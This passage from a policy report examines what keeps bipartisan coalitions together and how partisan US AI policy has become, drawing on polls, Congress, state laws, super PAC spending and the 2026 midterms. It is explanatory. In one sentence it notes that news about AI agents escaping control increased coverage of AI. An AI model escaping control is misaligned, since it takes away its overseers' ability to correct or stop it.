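Bills to let churches build housing on their land are a better test, because supporters hoped such a modest idea would bring new people into the coalition. *Framing Futures* (Kahn and Furth, 2025) found that only 2 of 14 passed in the year to June 2025, both as parts of larger bills. *Advancing Pro-Housing Land-Use Policy at the State Level* (Lo and Freemark, 2025) likewise associates success with giving cities a choice of reforms and with pairing zoning bills with bills on housing finance and displacement. Supporters of the 2026 federal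 housing law call it the most comprehensive in at least 30 years (ABC13 Houston, *Bipartisan housing bill becomes law without Trump's signature*, 2026). A large bill gives legislators more to trade, which can outweigh the extra opposition it attracts.

The evidence that visible benefits hold a coalition together is weaker still. Few people can tell which law lowered their rent, even though everyone can see what a home costs, and the drawbacks of a new building, such as traffic and crowded schools, fall on its neighbours. The benefits of prison reform were even harder for voters to see, because crimes by released prisoners make the news and nobody notices the crimes that don't happen. The prison reform coalition nevertheless lasted more than a decade.

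### Reforms that loosen government control

Most of the coalitions that survived worked to remove restrictions. Zoning reform lets owners build, prison reform releases prisoners sooner, and the nuclear laws make reactors easier to license. Climate legislation, which would have added restrictions, failed.

Dagan and Teles (2014) argue in *How Unlikely Allies Can Roll Back America's Prison Boom* that as conservatives became more hostile to government in general, many younger ones began to distrust prisons and the military as much as public schools and social insurance. Their move to the right gave them something in common with Democrats who already thought the state had too much power over prisoners. Hurlburt and Polimedio found that nearly all the alliances they reviewed appealed to personal liberty, shared moral values or saving money. Libertarians and environmentalists in Georgia and Florida,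 for instance, worked together to expand access to solar power.

The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from the campaign to ban torture and close the prison at Guantánamo Bay. These measures would also have limited the state's power over individuals, and in 2008 both presidential candidates and President Bush supported them. But fear of terrorism evidently mattered more than distrust of government. By 2016 the two issues divided the parties completely, and human rights groups had fewer Republican allies than when they started.

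Politicians can also disagree about whose control a reform loosens. Slow Boring reports that when New Jersey's Democratic governor suggested relaxing zoning across the state, the Republican leader in the state Senate objected to any plan to "impose zoning requirements". He was defending the towns' power to regulate.

Some bipartisan laws do add controls. Bean and Teles note in *God and Climate* that all the major environmental laws of the 1970s and the 1990 revision of the Clean Air Act depended on Republican support. The parties still overlapped then, so these laws are weak evidence of what is possible today. No Child Left Behind is a more recent example, but Congress replaced key parts of it in 2015.

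The housing law of 2026 is the best current example of a new restriction passing with support from both parties. It limits purchases by large investors (Nunes, 2026, *ROAD to Housing Act passes House, Trump signature next*), but that limit passed inside a package that mostly removed restrictions. Legislators had introduced standalone bills with a similar aim in at least 28 states over two years, and by mid-2025 none had reached a floor vote.

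### What so few cases can show

The table covers only six cases, but eight features that are each either present or absent can combine in 256 ways, so many different explanations will fit the cases equally well. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows which coalitions held, which makes it tempting to find more good features in those.

A second problem is that housing, prison reform and nuclear power attract attention because they kept both parties' support. Suppose that 100 campaigns begin, that 80 of them recruit in-party messengers, and that one in five survives whether it has messengers or not. Sixteen of the 20 survivors will have messengers. Someone who studied only the survivors might credit the messengers, although 64 of the 80 failures had them too. The evangelical climate campaign is valuable because it had in-party messengers and still failed, and researchers rarely document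 such failures so well.

Some of these features may also result from low polarisation. Crosson and his colleagues found that groups are most likely to take party-line positions on unrelated subjects when their own issue is closely tied to one party. A movement may therefore have single-issue groups because its issue has not yet become partisan. Low polarisation could also explain a movement's messengers, since people speak up more readily when their party won't punish them.

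Comparisons within a case avoid some of these problems. The Senate voted on similar treaties from presidents of different parties. Republican legislatures in Georgia and Louisiana faced the same national rise in crime but made different choices. These comparisons draw attention to presidents and to politicians' incentives, and advocates have little power over either.

### What advocates can change

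Advocates can choose whom to recruit, what to put in a bill, how to share the credit, whether to comment on other subjects and how long to spend earning their partners' trust. The environmental movement spent too little time earning the trust of evangelicals. Lydia Bean said they were so far from the movement's decision-making table that "they weren't even at the kids' table."

Advocates cannot control the crime rate, who becomes the next president or which industries have influence in a party. They have only some choice about whether their policy loosens government control, because their goal may require new rules. Bean and Teles conclude that when a core group in a party opposes a policy, only a one-party strategy can work in the short term. Changing that group's mind, or persuading its allies to desert it, may take decades.

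### The features in order of evidence

This ranking adds a factor, the absence of a powerful opponent inside a party. The comparison suggests this matters more than how opponents divide between the parties.

1. No core party group has much to lose. Studies of successes and failures and Jochim's larger sample all support this, though Louisiana's coalition broke without such an opponent.
2. No president or party claims the issue. Thousands of Senate votes support this, but the First Step Act shows that a coalition can survive a president's embrace.
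3. The reform loosens government control. This fits most of the recent successes but not the campaign against torture.
4. Each side has its own reasons. Every surviving coalition had them, partly by definition, and so did some that broke.
5. In-party messengers support the cause. They helped to start prison reform but could not save the climate campaign.
6. Opponents come from both parties. State housing reform is the only clear example.
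7. Single-issue groups lead the campaign. They may be a sign that an issue has not become partisan rather than the reason.
8. Supporters divide the reform into small bills. The housing evidence points both ways.
9. Ordinary voters can see the benefits. Even in housing, they mostly see the problem.

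## How partisan has AI policy become?

Neither party had a settled position on AI when it first came before American legislatures. The parties in Congress have since moved apart, at least in how their members talk about it. Their voters still agree on a good deal, including several things that AI safety advocates want. State legislators also agreed on a good deal when three political scientists surveyed them in the winter of 2021–22, but that was before ChatGPT was released.

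### State legislators before ChatGPT

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

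About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two views, 73% chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern over the view that its benefits are tremendous and its risks manageable. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) differed little.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to act. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred lighter oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support giving government more capacity and expertise in AI, and they cared much more about hearing from private companies. Views of specific uses of AI were not always partisan. Similar shares of each party saw more risk than benefit in self-driving cars (28% of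 Democrats and 31% of Republicans), but Democrats were much more likely to see more risk than benefit in police use of AI (51% against 18%) and in autonomous weapons (65% against 29%).

With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, even a 15-point gap could have arisen by chance. The survey is therefore better evidence of disagreement between the parties than of agreement. The legislators who answered the email are also probably more interested in AI than the 98% who didn't.

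### Four laws in three states

Jacobson and colleagues looked for case studies among state laws from 2019 to 2022 that regulated AI rather than just setting up a task force. They found five and studied four, leaving out one from Alabama because its records were hard to get.

A 2019 Idaho law regulates software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The bill, from a Republican named Chaney, originally required proof that these tools were free of bias. Some committee members doubted that there was any racial bias to correct, and the bill only narrowly advanced. Chaney then dropped that requirement but kept another, which opens the tools' documents to public inspection with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's heavily Republican legislature passed the new version unanimously. A trade association of bail insurers had helped write it because the software threatened their business.

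In the same year, Illinois required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Both parties supported the bill. Two years later, the legislature considered an amendment that would make employers report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires to the state if they let AI alone decide whom to interview in person. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

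The sharpest contrast in partisanship is between two Colorado laws. In 2021 the state required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations testified against the bill or asked for large changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. The vote split along party lines. In 2022 Colorado paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. Six academics supported that bill and only two witnesses opposed it. Some Republicans voted for it, including several who had argued most forcefully against the insurance bill.

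### What set off a party fight

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that four things can trigger a partisan fight over a new issue: how people define the problem, which policy tools a bill uses, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue falls into. Legislators split along party lines when the problem was defined as racial bias, but not when it was defined as secrecy. They accepted notice and consent requirements more readily than reporting requirements. Debates between industry and civil rights groups became a familiar partisan fight, while academics had some influence with both parties.

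The last trigger lets advocates try what the study calls "subsystem shopping", placing a new issue in whichever existing policy area is least divided. Facial recognition could have become another argument about policing, but Colorado's bill also covered schools, and Idaho's supporters presented theirs as a bill about how government uses AI in general. When an ACLU witness described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, legislators who had been unfriendly to the bill became interested.

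The idea is useful, but four laws are too few to test it well. Colorado's insurance bill regulated private business, concerned race and faced an experienced lobby. Its facial recognition bill mostly restrained government agencies, and its main corporate opponent was a young firm with little lobbying history. Any of these differences might explain the Republican votes. All four bills also became law, so the study can't show how often a trigger stops a bill from passing. The Idaho case is the most persuasive because the same legislators considered two versions of one bill. However, the amendment changed both the definition of the problem and the policy tool.

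Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the agreement was shallow. Republicans may accept a notice requirement because it costs businesses little and implies that the practice is acceptable, while Democrats may accept it because they can't yet get anything stronger. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that AI developers, who lobbied haphazardly in these years, have since become better organised. None of the four laws dealt with catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so they are only indirect evidence about AI safety.

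### Congress divides by party in what it says

In June 2026, Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, tried to establish where every member of Congress stood on AI. She found enough public statements and bills to classify 256 of them, including 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans. She usually classified members as critical if they had sponsored safeguards or spoken sceptically about AI, and as positive if they had argued for deregulation to advance it. She classified those truly in the middle as mixed.

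Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective". She emailed every member to check their label. Ten agreed to interviews, 38 more sent statements, and she changed some labels as a result. The objections came mostly from Democrats she had called critical, whose press officers said the word oversimplified their views. Dave Min of California, for example, had said that failing to deal with AI's effects could bring "a revolution", but then sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". She moved him and others like him to the mixed group. Her first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, for a total of close to 70% of the party, about the same as the positive share among Republicans. The one Republican office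 that asked for a change wanted to move from mixed to very positive.

Republicans in Congress therefore seem comfortable being the party in favour of AI, but many Democrats don't want to be the party against it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the industry's election spending affects members of Congress. Some Democrats also worry about falling behind China.

The labels are a poor guide to how members would vote on safety rules. One piece of evidence for a positive label was an article in which Mike Lee, the Utah Republican, called for faster permits for AI infrastructure. A senator could want both faster permits and government testing of models for dangerous abilities. No Republican Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation. She also had too little material to classify the other half of Congress, and members who have said nothing may be undecided.

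Recorded votes show much less division between the parties. The House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The shares of Republicans and Democrats voting for it differed by at most about 1 percentage point. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking most state AI laws for ten years. But few politicians would defend the images that the Take It Down Act bans, so the vote on it is weak evidence of how the parties would vote on a bill that imposed costs on AI developers.

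Members of Congress who worked on AI before 2025 say the parties have moved apart. In 2024, House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI, and all 24 endorsed its 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that much of this co-operation then "ground to a halt", and he blamed Trump's hands-off approach. Magaziner has a partisan reason to blame Trump, but Frances Lee's research on presidents makes his explanation plausible. The change is hard to measure because nobody made a database like Mathur's in 2024.

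### Nine questions to voters

Polls on AI appear to contradict each other, mostly because their questions cover different things. Some questions are about whether safety should come before speed. Gallup asked in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary with no named sponsor, covers an online poll of 1,007 likely voters and includes a plain choice between safety and innovation.

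Other questions are about the pace of AI or the people in charge of it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from late September 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Pew Research Center asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, as reported in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) covers confidence in the government and in companies.

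| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety ahead of innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 points |
| Create a formal review before advanced models are widely released | AI Policy Institute, in Star-Telegram | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
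| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 points |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Extremely or very important that the US leads in AI | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 34% | 54% | 20 points |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, in Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
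| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 4% | 40% | 36 points |

Pew counts people who lean towards a party as supporters of that party, and the samples range from all adults to likely voters, so differences of a few points between rows mean little.

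### Agreement on safety rules

Partisan gaps are smallest on whether safety should come before speed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults, and similar shares of each party, called keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important goal for the government.

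Republican voters also seem less wary of regulators than the Republican state legislators of 2022 were. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports a survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test. Asked to choose in a September 2026 poll, 64% of likely voters said the government needed to regulate AI and 26% said it should stay out of the way and let the free market decide (Rasmussen Reports, *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*).

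People can tell a pollster they favour safety without giving anything up. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, and hardly any of these questions mention a bill or the politicians behind it. In Cohen's experiments with welfare plans, adding a party's endorsement was enough to reverse people's preferences. Annenberg's question is harder for Republicans because it implies the government should be doing more, and 39% of them thought the government had regulated AI about the right amount. The answers may also partly reflect what people think of the current administration.

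### Slowing down while China races

Republicans care more than Democrats about leading the world in AI, so answers to a poll question about slowing AI down depend on how the question mentions other countries. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI's risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose caution, though majorities of both parties did.

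Respondents to the Politico Poll of September 2026 split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. But in an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026).

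A politician who wants to turn Republican voters against a safety bill will probably say that it helps China. Several of the Republicans who replied to Mathur already talk about AI this way.

### AI companies and the parties

Opinions of AI companies have become more partisan. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, reported in May 2026, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, although the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Republicans' opinions of AI companies therefore do not simply follow the administration's.

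Voters have not decided which party handles AI better, though some polls suggest otherwise. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage. A week later, Rasmussen gave Democrats a significant one. A Fox News (2026) poll in April had Democrats ahead 51% to 46%, within the margin of error.

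Neither party has issue ownership of AI yet. In an AP-NORC poll that offered "neither" as an answer, 39% of people trusted neither party on AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI. By comparison, 84% of each party's supporters preferred their own party on nuclear weapons.

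Trump has not persuaded most of his own party's voters to support his AI policy either. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and another 42% were unsure. While 73% of Republicans wanted safety to come first, more of them thought he put innovation first (42%) than safety (28%). Many have evidently either not noticed his position or not followed it.

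They may not have had much reason to notice. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Coverage of the subject has since increased with news about AI agents escaping control.

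### Is the gap growing?

Partisan division over AI policy has grown on some questions. Only a few polls have tracked both parties' answers to the same question over time, and Pew's figures are the most informative. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, that share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats, widening the gap from 1 point to 12.

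In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. In 2026, under Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats doubted it. The gap between the parties was almost as large as before (13 points, down from 16), but Democrats were now the more doubtful party. Much of this disagreement is presumably about who is president, so it could reverse again when a new president takes office in 2029.

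Worry about jobs may be starting to divide the parties too. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of workers and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in the fear of losing a job to AI until the end of 2025. By early 2026 the gap was 4.2 points. Democrats also used AI more often at work, but that difference became insignificant once Bloom and Makridis accounted for education, so it may not come from politics.

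Other evidence suggests that general attitudes to AI had not divided along party lines by late 2025. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, found results similar to its 2022 survey, and concluded that AI "is not a polarized issue". The parties did differ in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

There is no sign that the partisan gap on safety rules is widening. The 7-point gap in September 2026 is close to the 9 points Gallup found in 2025, although the questions differed too much to establish a trend. All these polls were taken before the November midterms, so they can't show whether the campaign changed anyone's mind.

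Members of Congress are thus more divided than voters, which fits Carmines and Stimson's theory that politicians divide over an issue before voters do. Among voters, the clearest partisan divisions are over the pace of AI, the importance of beating China and Trump's policy. Distrust of AI companies divides the parties less, but that gap has most clearly grown. Majorities in both parties still want human control, safety before speed and a government review of the most powerful models. Nobody knows how far state legislators have moved since 2022.

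## Who makes up the AI safety coalition, and how has it fared?

Most voters in both parties want AI companies to meet safety standards, but the people campaigning for rules have different worries from one another. Some fear losing control of advanced AI. Others want to protect children from chatbots, workers from replacement, or a town's water from a data centre. In 2025 they worked together to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws. They went into the 2026 midterms without a federal safety law, and in those elections they gained many more new allies among Democrats than among Republicans.

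### What the members want

The groups most concerned with catastrophe include Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, which work with both parties, and the Alliance for Secure AI, run by the campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) says this camp wants binding rules for the leading AI companies and believes that both parties must take up the issue as their own.

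Child-safety campaigners are more concerned with products already on sale. In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide, testified to senators about the chatbot they say encouraged him. They are suing its maker, OpenAI. Unions worry mainly about jobs, and two that represent teachers and professors support the Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigns against politicians close to the AI industry.

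Populists on the right distrust the technology companies and their influence on Trump. They include Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the group Humans First. Religious conservatives further object that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them, as Steinhauser explained in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. But they don't all want less AI. A group of ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", while Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called building such machines one of the most blasphemous things a person could do.

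On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders, who worries about lost jobs and the power of billionaires, called in December 2025 for a national pause on new data centres. Many local opponents have more practical complaints that have little to do with whether an AI model is safe. When researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked people in August 2026 to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

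### Where they agree and disagree

Most of these people think companies should be held responsible for the harm they cause and states should be free to regulate. Some politicians also take up several of the causes. In 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced one bill to make developers submit advanced models for federal testing and another to keep AI companions away from children.

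The coalition's members disagree more about remedies. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wants protection for children but otherwise prefers light regulation. A town may be satisfied once a data center developer pays for its own electricity, even if nobody tests the models inside the building. A law requiring those tests would still let construction go ahead. Some critics of the industry don't accept the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist, told Woolf that statistical processing of stored data could not threaten humanity, though mass unemployment might.

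They also disagree about party politics. A camp that Gage calls the AI Populists thinks the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. It wants to make the industry's money a political liability and make the Democrats the party that stands up to the companies. Both aims are awkward for the safety groups, which want Republican allies and whose best-funded political network has received large donations from Anthropic, an AI developer.

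### The fight over state laws

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending bill. The ban was an extreme form of federal preemption (a national law or rule overriding state laws on the same subject) because it offered no federal rules to replace the state rules it blocked.

Few people noticed the ban until the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban, which she called a violation of states' rights. Paxton realised that the ban would undo a child-protection law Texas had just passed, and that her legislature would not meet again for two years. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. They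 supported Trump's bill and his aim of American dominance in AI, but opposed a provision that would stop them from protecting their citizens. Union leaders, Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey opposed the ban from the left.

Republicans were using a budget procedure that let them pass the bill without Democratic votes. They held 53 Senate seats, so four defections could defeat a provision that no Democrat supported. Hawley opposed the ban early, and Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also objected. Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main defender, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws. Bannon and others complained angrily to Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. She joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing to remove the ban, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1.

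That margin greatly overstates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there", and even Cruz voted to remove the ban. The earlier rebellion is better evidence of real support, because Hawley and the others opposed the ban when their party's leaders still hoped to pass it.

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to get part of the same result by executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. An order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much the states want the money.

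Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state ones, but told them to exempt certain subjects, including child safety and data-centre infrastructure. The exemptions cover much of what Paxton and the local opponents of data centres care about, but not state laws on catastrophic risk. A preemption bill like this could separate the safety groups from some of the allies who helped them in 2025.

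### Is it easier to block than to pass?

The opponents of the ban only had to agree that states should remain free to act. Paxton could oppose it out of concern about children, Greene about states' rights and Markey about corporate power. To write a federal law, they would have to agree on what to regulate, and each choice can lose some of their support. A federal law also usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, whereas a few Republican senators could stop the ban. Hurlburt and Polimedio saw the same weakness in most of the coalitions they compared.

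Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation was more hopeful. He pointed to the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025 with Melania Trump's support. But he also called that law "pretty unobjectionably good", and some people will object to a bill that imposes testing on AI companies.

Parts of the coalition have passed state laws, including Texas's protections for children and New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of the most powerful models. The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 2026. Congress must also decide whether any federal bill should override state laws, as one 2026 proposal would do in exchange for federal safety rules.

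### Two networks, each with an arm for each party

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife are among the other major donors.

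A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to push for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to a nonprofit associated with the network, according to Gage. The company barred the use of its money for elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*), but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PACs.

Leading the Future and Public First have opposite aims, but both tried to stay outside party lines by setting up separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans. Leading the Future's arms are Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Public First's are Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

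Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge calculates a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all primaries.

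Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, an author of a law it disliked, but it did not elect an opponent of regulation. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and lost. The race is weak evidence of how voters judge AI safety, because those who supported it could choose either man.

The networks spent much less in close races after that. Before the November vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Tomorrow Together, led by veterans of Democratic politics, and the Guardrails Alliance were more willing to attack, and tried to defeat politicians they considered too friendly to the industry.

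The table gives the main November results that Gage lists. It leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future's candidates won.

| Group | Position | November result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation | Three Republicans it backed lost; one Democrat won |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Pro-AI, supports Republicans | Three Republicans it backed lost |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Four Democrats it backed won; one Republican won and four lost |
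| Tomorrow Together | Against the industry's allies | All six Republicans it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Against the industry's allies | All four Republicans and the one Democrat it opposed lost |

AI super PACs spent an estimated $72.3 million to $79 million in total. The safety and populist groups accounted for $44.4 million of the lower figure, so the industry's critics outspent its defenders.

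Leading the Future's most expensive loss in a close November race was in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican senator, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the race. Estimates of the group's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

### Data centres become a campaign issue

On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in 40. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large data centres that seek tax breaks, according to the Semafor report quoted in Merchant (2026), *A generative election*. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, use a longer list and count 44 of 47 measures that went against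 the industry, with 77% of votes in favour of restrictions.

The results are lopsided, but few Americans took part. The 265,967 votes that Slade and colleagues counted amount to about one for every 450 cast in House elections that day. Towns usually hold such votes after residents have organised against a project, so the results probably exaggerate national opposition. The count of 41 includes a Kansas measure against large battery storage.

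In the Massachusetts survey, 65% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (52%) were opposed, but the 24-point gap between them was about three times as wide as the gap on whether safety should come before speed.

Politicians are further apart. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. NOTUS had found a clear division in June, but it gave each member a single label, which could have combined views on data centres with views on safety.

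Party leaders helped widen this difference. In August, Trump wrote that only communities that wanted to be "backwards and poor" should refuse data centres. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, almost twice as much as all the AI super PACs spent in total. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Local opponents may bring more voters to the coalition than any other group, but their issue is also the one that most divides Congress by party.

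### AI or the national swing?

Democrats won both chambers. A month after the election, they had 259 House seats, with three races undecided, and led the national House vote by 14.2 points (Beeton, 2026, *Elections Have Consequences*). *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists several causes of the result that were not directly related to AI, including high prices, the war in Iran and the usual losses of the president's party.

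Party explains the results in the table better than AI policy does. Some groups were active in the same races, so the table covers only 24 different candidates. Five of the six Democrats won, and 17 of the 18 Republicans lost. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's, but four of Public First's five lost, and the fifth, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, was a sitting senator in a Republican state. In one Florida district the two networks supported opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat won.

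The national swing can't explain why Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom the Guardrails Alliance opposed, lost his seat. But this is only one race, and the group chose to get involved in it.

Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI boosters. This looks like evidence of a backlash, though it would be stronger evidence if boosters were rarer among the Republicans who won. One of the 13 was Brian Fitzpatrick, who lost despite frequently dissenting from his party.

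Republicans still probably lost some votes over AI. The Massachusetts researchers suggest that the party's ties to an unpopular industry contributed to its losses, though their survey can't show how many votes changed. Data centres also gave candidates a concrete way to talk about electricity bills and political favours. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption" and that data centres seemed to voters like an example of both. AI's effect therefore can't be cleanly separated from that of the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who favour regulation, also call AI's influence on the congressional results unclear.

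Other advocates were less cautious. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Kleinman (2026) said that Americans in "ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. He complained of chatbot companions for children, the replacement of workers and unwanted data centres, but did not mention catastrophe, although the institute was founded to reduce extreme risks from technology. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but did not dwell on the Republicans it had backed who lost.

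Leading the Future, the industry's main network, presented the election as the start of a longer effort. It still had just over $20 million, and said that "2028 will show who actually cares". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed won, but it put most of its general-election money into safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how backing safe candidates makes a group's record look better. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI super PACs modelled themselves, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

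Some Republicans accept that AI hurt them. Sean Spicer, another former Trump press secretary, argued two days after the vote that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028 (*Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*).

### What the new Congress may do

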